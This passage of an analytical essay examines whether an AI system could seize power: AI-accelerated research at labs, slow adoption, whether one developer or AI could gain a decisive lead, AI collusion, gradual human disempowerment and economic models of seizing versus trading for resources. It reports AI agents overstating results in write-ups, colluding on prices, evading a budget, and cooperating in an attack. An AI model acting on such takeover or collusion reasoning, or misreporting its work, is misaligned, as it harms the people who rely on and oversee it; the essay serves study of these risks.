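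The public part of the case relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. On those figures, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

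Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone would need to work out whether *r* is above 1. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

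The result was higher than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.) Anthropic seems to have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

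Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce this result. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If they used to account for half of all progress, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra assumes they are improving two to three times as fast. She also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which means the gain in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easier discoveries are now running out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve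 times.

Cotra concludes that, if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation can also support the opposite view. If doubling the pace of progress took ten times as much labour, the bottleneck is already severe, and doubling the pace again would take at least another fourfold increase in labour. How hard that is depends on how quickly the labour gain is growing. A company that went from almost no gain to a tenfold gain in about a year might well manage another fourfold increase soon.

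Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab's own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

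A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to conflict with the lab's safety report, but both may be true, since AI could help with many steps of the work without yet making the whole process much faster. A company can also release models more often without making larger gains in total. And a lab's head has more reason to sound impressive in an interview than the staff have when they write its safety report. The report's finding is the better evidence about the period it covers, though it may already be out of date.

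Neither company has automated research in the sense that Eth and Davidson's model requires. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers reported "signs of life". For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

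By late 2026, AI was probably speeding up research considerably in at least one leading company, while people still supplied most of the important ideas. This is roughly what one would expect shortly before a software explosion, but also if AI were about to affect research as powerful new tools have affected other work, making it faster by some factor until progress was limited by what the tool can't do.

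### Why adoption might be slow

A better model gives its owner power only when somebody uses it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that putting a model to use takes much longer than inventing it. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and institutions change how they work. They expect the full economic effects of AI to take decades.

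Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned whole factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will need similar changes. They also argue that developers can't train AI to do some tasks safely from data alone. Companies building self-driving cars, for example, had to test them on real roads in small steps, because a mistake could kill someone.

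Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about figures for AI's popularity. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most of them used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they pointed to OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nearly a year after OpenAI released the first, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users were using one on a given day. They also explained that "normal" didn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too.

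Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI very quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval. Todd's revenue figures support them to some extent, since an eightfold rise suggests that customers find AI useful. But a company's revenue can grow very fast and still be a tiny part of the economy.

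In a joint article in *Asterisk* in November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might exist and how fast it could change the world.

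The argument about slow adoption applies better to some routes to power than others. An AI that tries to run the world's hospitals and power grids has to wait for cautious owners to hand over the work. One that sets up new companies can design them around AI from the start, as some new factories were designed around electric motors, though it will still need customers and permits. An AI lab that uses its own models for research needs hardly any outside adoption, because it builds the models, uses them and sets its own working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence therefore weakens the argument for rapid growth least where that argument relies on the software feedback loop.

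### How long each step takes

The routes to power also differ in how long each step takes once someone has decided on it. The times below are typical for people and companies today.

| Step | Typical time | What causes most of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Milliseconds for one order, days or weeks for a large position | Finding enough people to trade with |
| Changing software | Hours to weeks | Testing |
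| Training a large model from scratch | Months | Compute |
| Getting an American patent | More than two years | Examiners |
| Building an advanced chip factory | Three to four years | Construction and specialised machines |
| Building a power plant | One or two years for solar, about ten for the latest American reactors | Permits, equipment, construction |

Construction times leave out some of the delay. American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically asked for a grid connection about five years earlier. An AI could write the application in a minute, but it would still have to wait in the queue for a connection.

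Enough money and few scruples can shorten some of these times. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. Instead of waiting for a full grid connection, it brought in gas turbines on trailers, which environmental groups said it was running without the permits it needed. But xAI bought its chips and turbines from companies that had spent years building the factories to make them. If many buyers tried this at once, they would have to wait for more factories to be built.

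Faster software can make up for slow construction for a while, because it gets more out of existing chips. A company that doubles the efficiency of its models can do as much extra work as if it had built a second set of data centres, and it can start the same day. An AI might therefore gain much more research ability, and the money and influence that come with it, before anyone finishes a new power station. It would become independent of human suppliers much more slowly, since better software doesn't mine copper or replace worn-out transformers.

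## Whether one system would pull ahead of all others

An AI could grow very fast and still not dominate, because its rivals might grow just as fast. To dominate, it would need a lead over all of them that was large enough to overcome resistance and lasted long enough to use. Long before today's AI companies existed, people were arguing about whether any system could get such a lead. The record of those companies now provides some evidence.

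### Bostrom's case for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that one project is more likely to pull ahead if the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human abilities, is fast. If it takes only days or weeks, two projects are very unlikely to go through it at the same time. For six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, Bostrom found that the second country was between about one month and 60 months behind the first. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever be far ahead.

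If takeoff lasts about a year, one system may or may not pull ahead of all others. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead. Its AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. At that point the nearest rival's AI is still three months away from doing most of the work of improving itself, so a six-month lead has become a large gap in capability.

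Rivals can copy a leader, which normally helps them catch up. Bostrom compares them to cyclists, who ride more easily behind someone else but lose that shelter if they fall too far back. Rivals that fell too far behind might not understand the leader's methods well enough to copy them. An AI might also leak fewer secrets than a company, where some employees sell secrets or leave for a competitor. Companies also become less efficient as they grow, partly because employees pursue their own interests. An AI whose parts all had the same goals would have neither problem.

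Bostrom also thinks an AI would be more willing than people to use a decisive lead. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured threatening or launching a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. The American government instead proposed an international agency to control nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected. People hold back from seizing power for several reasons. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it, and many feel bound by rules. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 can take power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 can then exclude the other 25. An AI with a single set of goals would not face this last risk, and the other reasons might not apply to it either.

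A large enough lead could also make dominance easy. In the article *Superintelligent takeover*, which draws on Bostrom's chapter, Walker imagines a country with a superintelligent system persuading other countries to give up their own AI for the sake of global unity.

The argument about willingness matters only if a system gets the lead. Bostrom himself expects governments to take over any project on their territory that seems close to a takeoff, and says a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign project. A company could therefore be well ahead of its competitors and still lose its AI to a government before the AI was ready to act.

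### Kokotajlo's argument for a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He borrowed Paul Christiano's assumption that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily beat those built 30 years before. Using the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time, he guessed that Germany in 1939 was about that far ahead of the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year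 lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

He also answered the objection that a winner would have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the world has published 1,000 useful ideas, the leading project has 100 secret ones, and nine rivals have 50 each. The rivals have up to 450 secrets between them, but if they don't share, each can use only 1,050 ideas. The leader can use 1,100, so it stays ahead of each of them.

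The military comparison leaves out supplies. A German army of 1939 that arrived in 1910 would soon have needed fuel, spare parts and ammunition that no factory in the world could make. More importantly, no country got 30 years ahead of its main rivals during the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to protect its lead by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater memorized the designs of cotton-spinning machines, left anyway in 1789, and helped start a mill in Rhode Island the following year. Kokotajlo replies that a single AI project leaks much less than a whole economy, and that faster progress gives spies less time.

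### Hanson's case for many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky began on a blog in 2008 and continued on stage in 2011. "Foom" is a nickname for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought a small project had little chance of overtaking the world, though he agreed that somebody should work on the possibility.

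Hanson compared such a project to UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its own tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team spent years using them that way. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought it failed because effective tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

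Hanson applied the same reasoning to intelligence in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, about Bostrom's book. He thinks "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, which depend on many separate skills. He argues that to overtake the world, a project would have to improve thousands of skills faster than everybody else, and that keeping its improvements secret would cost it the income from selling them. He compares Bostrom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make a whole city bow to him.

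According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson draws some support from studies finding that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional bigger one. He also cites history. Early humans displaced their closest relatives almost completely because the groups had few ways to trade or share techniques. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking land and through their neighbours copying them. Industry gave northern Europe an advantage, but the region needed trading partners, and others could copy its methods. Hanson thinks winners have gained less over time mainly because information has become easier to copy.

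Yudkowsky replied that AI projects were more like separate species than trading partners, because each wrote most of its own code. He also doubted that intelligence needed thousands of deep insights. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, most of it probably junk. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the difference in power between the two species is far larger than that.

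The AI systems of 2026 partly support both accounts. They support Yudkowsky's in that one general design, the transformer, underlies models that write code, prove theorems and run shops, so nobody had to build a separate module for each skill. But Google researchers published the design in 2017, many companies adopted it, and they needed years of small improvements and enormous numbers of chips to produce today's models, which supports Hanson. He was badly wrong about timing, since he wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", but his argument about copying doesn't depend on the date.

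One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that a new way of looking at a problem can change things faster than thousands of improvements. The reader's examples included Ignaz Semmelweis, who reduced deaths in a maternity clinic by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean, who reorganised shipping around standard containers. But neither man came close to dominating his field, and both examples fit Hanson's view better. Most doctors rejected Semmelweis's advice during his lifetime, and container shipping took many years to spread because it needed new ships, cranes and ports.

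In his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson points out that very large technical jumps, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each rare. A reader replied that the first two tend to go together, because an AI that could improve itself would also progress quickly. If, for example, each has a 10 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in 1,000. If a broadly useful technology instead has a 50 per cent chance of arriving as a large jump, the chance rises to one in 200.

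### Christiano on investors and the size of the jump

Christiano's argument about investors, which Xu and Shulman used to value an escaped model, also counts against a single winner. By that argument, before anyone can build a system able to take over the world, somebody should already have paid for a somewhat weaker one, and before that for one weaker still. Many systems nearly as good as the dangerous one should therefore already exist by the time anyone can build it.

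In the comments on KatjaGrace's reading-group post, diegocaleiro argued that a winner needn't produce half of the world's output, because control of the northern hemisphere's armies might be enough. Christiano replied that a small project would still need an enormous jump. Even if a team with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, it would have only a modest share of world output (about 8 per cent at today's output of roughly $120 trillion a year). With a 1,000-fold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought that others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources unpunished. He did think a small company could win if the world suddenly found that one kind of research capacity mattered more than anything else. A company with 0.01 per cent of all resources might then end up with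 90 per cent of them.

In reply, diegocaleiro suggested that an AI could also weaken its opponents by disrupting their cooperation, as the Italian mafia did with the police.

Heavy investment has made a surprise from a small team less likely, but it has also brought the largest companies closer to the size at which dominance is imaginable. A company that spends $200 billion a year would have to become about 600 times as productive to match the world's output, compared with 120,000 times for a team that spends $1 billion. Even if several systems were nearly equal, the owners of the others might be unable to resist the best one. Share prices give little warning that an AI could take over for its own purposes, because investors pay for profits they expect to receive, and they would receive none from such a takeover.

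Christiano's doubts apply mainly to companies and other small groups. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company wouldn't have to fight the American government if it could take it over through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks. He usually imagines that the company's own AIs would already be running the company.

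### Why resisting may be easier than conquering

A rival may not need to keep up with the leader to resist it. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that developing the means to resist usually takes less time than developing the means to dominate. North Korea, for example, is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Wu adds that a leader may not know about all of its rivals, and that it may reach a bottleneck while they catch up.

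Wu also distinguishes a breakthrough from the power it might bring. Chemists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody exploded an atomic bomb until July 1945, and even then the United States didn't gain control of the world. During such a delay, rivals can make the same discovery or find a defence against it.

The example is less reassuring than Wu suggests. The Soviet Union also knew about fission and had spies inside the American project, but it took another four years to build a bomb. Rivals may have much less time with software, because its owner can use a new ability as soon as training ends. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, typically broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in less than a day. Deterrence also works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and a rival might have no reason to retaliate against an AI that had quietly gained access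 to its computers.

Wu's argument is strongest for states with nuclear weapons and loyal people in charge of them. It is much weaker for an AI company, whose main assets are model weights and computers that an intruder could copy or disable. Such a company's ability to resist may depend mostly on whether a government protected it.

### How far apart the leading developers are

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no company leads in everything. Google overtook OpenAI in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation within about two months. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in that simulation but made 11 of the 12 sales in a trial with real customers.

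The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by about three months on average. Secrecy has delayed copying but not prevented it. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as o1 in mathematics and coding, with a paper explaining how to train it.

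So far, the record fits Hanson's and Christiano's views better than Bostrom's. Several companies have built similar systems within months of each other, and investors have put large sums into AI well before any of those systems could take over the world.

However, comparisons of public models may understate the leader's advantage. OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve hundreds of open mathematical problems in October 2026, and outsiders can't tell how close its competitors' unreleased models are. Kokotajlo predicted that leading companies would "go quiet" as research accelerated, using public discoveries while hiding their own. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's study because it could help other developers, which is a small sign of such secrecy.

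The companies may also be accelerating at different rates. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google reported no significant acceleration in its own research. If two companies start level and only one doubles its pace, after a year it will have made two years' progress at the old rate, and its rival will need another year to reach the same point. If the rival then doubles its pace too, the gap shrinks to six months, but it remains for as long as both companies move at the same pace.

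### What a lead of a few months is worth

A lead of a few months means more when progress is fast. If a system's abilities, on some suitable measure, double every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has a system 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival's:

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
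| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

A lead in time that hardly matters today could become overwhelming even if it grew no longer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, failed every attempt at the UK institute's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, succeeded in every run it finished. If two companies had been that far apart, the leader could have broken into networks that its rival couldn't, at least until the rival's next model arrived. The leader could also have used the time to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

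But a lead may shrink as research speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If public research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same secrets put the leader only a little over five weeks ahead. Ten times as much research now happens each week, but the lead lasts a tenth as many weeks, so the leader is no better off than before.

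Kokotajlo compares two developers to identical cars that accelerate along the same motorway slip road. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If a strong wind pushes both cars forward, the gap in time shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. In his example, the leader's lead in time shrinks dramatically because 90 per cent of its new ideas come from outside.

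The source of the acceleration therefore matters a great deal. If a company's own AI does most of the research and the company keeps the results, its lead can last while progress speeds up, and the figures in the table apply. If most of the useful discoveries become public, a single winner is much less likely. Kokotajlo guesses that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

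A reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as the research does, because they depend on people, and that secrets would then accumulate faster than they leaked out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. He still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of fast growth.

### Whether thousands of copies are one system

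The number of rivals also depends on what counts as one system. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with its own task, instructions and memory. The copies share the same weights but may have different aims. If every copy wants the same thing for the world as a whole, such as more proofs of mathematical theorems, they have no reason to fight. If each wants to keep itself running or to finish its own task, they can compete for the same chips.

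Bostrom's claim that an AI would avoid internal conflict depends on what the AI wants. Wu, who otherwise doubts the case for a single winner, accepts that the parts of an AI would never betray it. That is safe to assume if the parts all have the same goal for the world, but current training doesn't guarantee that they would.

Copies of the same AI system may still cooperate more easily than strangers. Suppose that two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Strangers may each be tempted to betray the other for the 5 points. Two copies that know they will reason identically also know they will make the same choice, so they can only both get 3 or both get 1, which gives them good reason to cooperate. This reason is weaker if the copies have different instructions and memories, because their choices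 are then less predictable.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on at least two models and cooperated without anyone planning it, but about 500 of them did not join the attack. Evidently, copies of a model don't always behave as a single agent, even when they can communicate.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would want to design better versions of itself, but only ones that would still pursue its goals. An AI that didn't know how to ensure this would have reason to fear its successor as well as its competitors. It might improve itself more slowly, or not at all, and lose some of the lead that Bostrom expects it to gain.

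A world that seems to have many AI systems may have very few independent ones, because millions of businesses may all use models from the same three companies.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

In a 2007 talk, part of which a reader transcribed for KatjaGrace's reading group, Omohundro hoped for a large community of AIs and people living under a constitution. He said humans would probably be too slow to monitor AIs, but the AIs could monitor one another and would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. According to Yudkowsky in their debate, Hanson similarly expects AIs to keep to the existing legal system because they couldn't coordinate to break it without risking their own legal protection. Wu adds that some AIs might protect humans just to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

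Yudkowsky and Soares think that the AIs might instead reach an agreement that left humans out, since a group that had divided up the world's resources would not want to share them with newcomers. Kokotajlo imagines powerful AIs joining in something like a coup or revolution and setting up a new order that suited them better. Human law would not restrain such a coalition if its members could protect one another without that law.

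A coalition of AIs would face the problem Bostrom described among human conspirators. Some members could later exclude the others, and any member could betray the plan to humans for a reward. The AIs might try to build trust by examining one another's weights. But researchers can't yet reliably tell a model's goals from its weights, so this would require a considerable advance.

Economists' models of price-fixing show how the number of members matters. Suppose that *n* firms share a profit equally each year, and that a firm which cheats takes the whole profit once and gets nothing afterwards. If firms value next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, each does at least as well by remaining loyal when

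δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two firms can sustain collusion if δ, the weight each gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.5, but ten firms need a δ of at least 0.9. Having more independent AI systems should therefore make collusion harder. But AIs with very long-term goals might be patient enough to collude even in a large group. The comparison also fails if the AIs are planning a single seizure of power, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish a system that breaks the agreement.

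AI agents already collude in some settings. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues cite experiments in which agents divided up markets without being told to. They warn that agents that seem well behaved on their own may collude as a group, and that tests of single agents would miss this. They propose public rules on what each agent may do, with monitoring, rewards and penalties while the agents are running.

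Agents can also refuse to collude or help to stop misconduct. Claude Opus 5 pursued price cartels in Andon Labs' competitive vending-machine games, but its successor always rejected collusion. In the *RSIGym* experiment, a monitoring agent raised the alarm about a research agent that was trying to get round its budget. So whether AIs check one another depends partly on how developers train them and what jobs they are given. None of these agents had a realistic chance of sharing control of the world, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what they would do if they had one.

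### How people could lose control without a winner

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system became dominant, AI improved only gradually and no AIs coordinated to seek power. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but even more because all three have always needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.

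AI could remove the economy's need for human workers. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. Workers will then receive less money and have less influence over what the economy produces. Workers and employers who expect this will also invest less in human skills, which will speed up the change.

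People might not become poorer at first. Suppose output grows tenfold while workers' share of it falls from 60 to 10 per cent. Total pay rises by two thirds, even though workers' influence over the economy has fallen sharply. If their share falls to 3 per cent instead, total pay halves. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people remain well off but lose economic influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

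Governments might also become less responsive. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has reason to educate them and take account of their wishes, and it would have less reason if it lived on taxes from AI companies instead. Oil-rich countries offer an imperfect test of this. Kuwait's government gets most of its money from oil and gives citizens generous benefits, but the ruling family holds most of the power. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Existing democracies might therefore survive a similar change, though oil has never replaced most of a country's workers, police officers and soldiers.

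Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make it harder to prevent losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on shaping public opinion and lobbying against laws that protect workers. Culture might also lose a safeguard. Ideologies that destroyed their followers used to die out with them, but an ideology that AI systems could spread would not depend on human followers.

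*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. It concludes that much of the response would have to address how society uses AI and whether people's needs are met. Training each model to follow its owner's instructions wouldn't be enough, because the owners' interests might lead them to replace people.

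The main reason to doubt that the process would run to completion is that it would be slow enough for people to notice and respond. Voters could tax AI profits and give everyone a share, or reserve certain decisions for humans. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A major political reaction could interrupt both. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the people who benefit from automation would gain influence over the institutions that might restrain it, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

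This kind of loss could leave finance, inventions and infrastructure under AI control even if the AIs did only what their owners asked, so it wouldn't confirm the argument about power-seeking. People might still own the companies and power stations on paper but no longer understand them well enough to run them or to judge the advice they received. Competition between AI companies would not prevent this, and could speed it up, because each company would be under pressure to replace people before its rivals did. If a government broke up a dominant AI company, a takeover by one system would be less likely, but the pressure to replace people might increase.

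## When seizing resources pays better than trade

An AI that could seize a factory might still do better to buy what the factory makes. The theorems about power-seeking compare the options that power brings and mostly ignore what an AI must give up to get it. Several economists and lawyers have asked what an AI would do if it had to give something up to gain power and could trade instead.

### Paying for strength

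In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans starts from a model called the jungle. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and people can't join forces. Gans adds an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, an example he borrows from Bostrom. His first proposition is that if the AI is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything.

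A new AI would have neither advantage. A paperclip factory can use only a few materials, so the AI would first have to spend resources on finding ways to use others. It would also start with a strength of 0. Reaching strength *y* uses up c(*y*) in resources and lets the AI take whatever people weaker than *y* hold. The AI picks the strength that leaves it with the most after subtracting c(*y*).

Suppose that the world's resources add up to 1, that people of every strength hold equal amounts, and that c(*y*) = *ky*²/2, where *k* measures how expensive strength is. The AI then keeps

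*y* − *ky*²/2

As the AI increases its strength *y*, it gains resources at a rate of 1 and loses them at a rate of *ky*, so it stops at *y* = 1/*k* unless *k* is 1 or less, in which case *y* reaches its maximum of 1 and the AI takes everything.

| *k* | Share the AI takes | What it spends | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | All | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
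| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Gans's second proposition generalises this: the AI takes everything if extra strength always brings in more than it costs.

The result also depends on who holds the resources. If people instead hold the same total in proportion to their strength, the AI takes everything when *k* is below 2 and nothing when it is above 2. Robbing the weak gains the AI little in this case, so it is worth robbing either everyone or no one. At *k* = 1.5, the AI takes all the resources, compared with two thirds when they are spread evenly. At *k* = 3, it takes none, compared with a third.

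An AI that starts with nothing also has to pay for each increase in strength out of what it has already taken. Gans's argument therefore works only if the first step is free, and he notes that philosophers usually assume the AI gets past this stage by persuading people or selling them services. If the AI had to buy computers worth 0.1 before it could take anything, it would be stuck unless somebody lent it the money, even if the whole plan would have returned several times its cost.

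The least realistic assumption is that no one can join forces. A robber may be stronger than any customer in a bank and still lose to the police. But an AI could also find allies, so allowing alliances would not always help its victims.

### An AI that could not trust its helpers

Gans then asks where the AI's strength would come from. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in it. This gives the paperclip AI the same problem that people have with AI. The specialist would want power rather than paperclips, would soon be the stronger of the two, and could take everything the paperclip AI had. The paperclip AI prefers some paperclips to none, so it never switches the specialist on, which is Gans's third proposition. It can still use specialists in research, because it can withhold resources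 from them.

The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist the goal of handing over everything it seized. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be certain it had finished. It would keep gathering power and would not switch itself off.

Gans concludes that such AIs would have to get their resources through voluntary trade, and therefore couldn't make people worse off. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. An AI that buys a lot of land or electricity raises the price for everyone else, and people who have nothing to sell to the AI would be poorer.

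Gans acknowledges that the third proposition fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its goals. The second proposition then applies again, and the AI may take everything. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself this way. Today's general-purpose models are evidence against his assumption about specialists, because they do many kinds of work. An AI could also gain strength without designing anything new, by running more copies of itself or hiring people. His argument is more convincing for a large upgrade, which would give an AI reason to fear its successor.

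### How three kinds of superintelligence might treat people

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers a harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any helpers. This AI gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs less than tolerating it, the AI expects to be punished for stealing, so it pays for its zinc. Thompson then weakens humanity's position in three steps.

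Thompson first imagines an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals in neighbouring areas. People can move and take their future output with them, so the local AI may "skim", taking little enough that they stay. In the second case, one AI rules everywhere and nobody can leave. It may still tax people rather than rob them, because people who lose everything stop producing much. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on why a settled dictator may treat subjects better than a passing bandit would.

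In both cases the choice depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything now, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming or taxing. If next year counts for a fraction δ of this year, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, then δ has to be at least two thirds.

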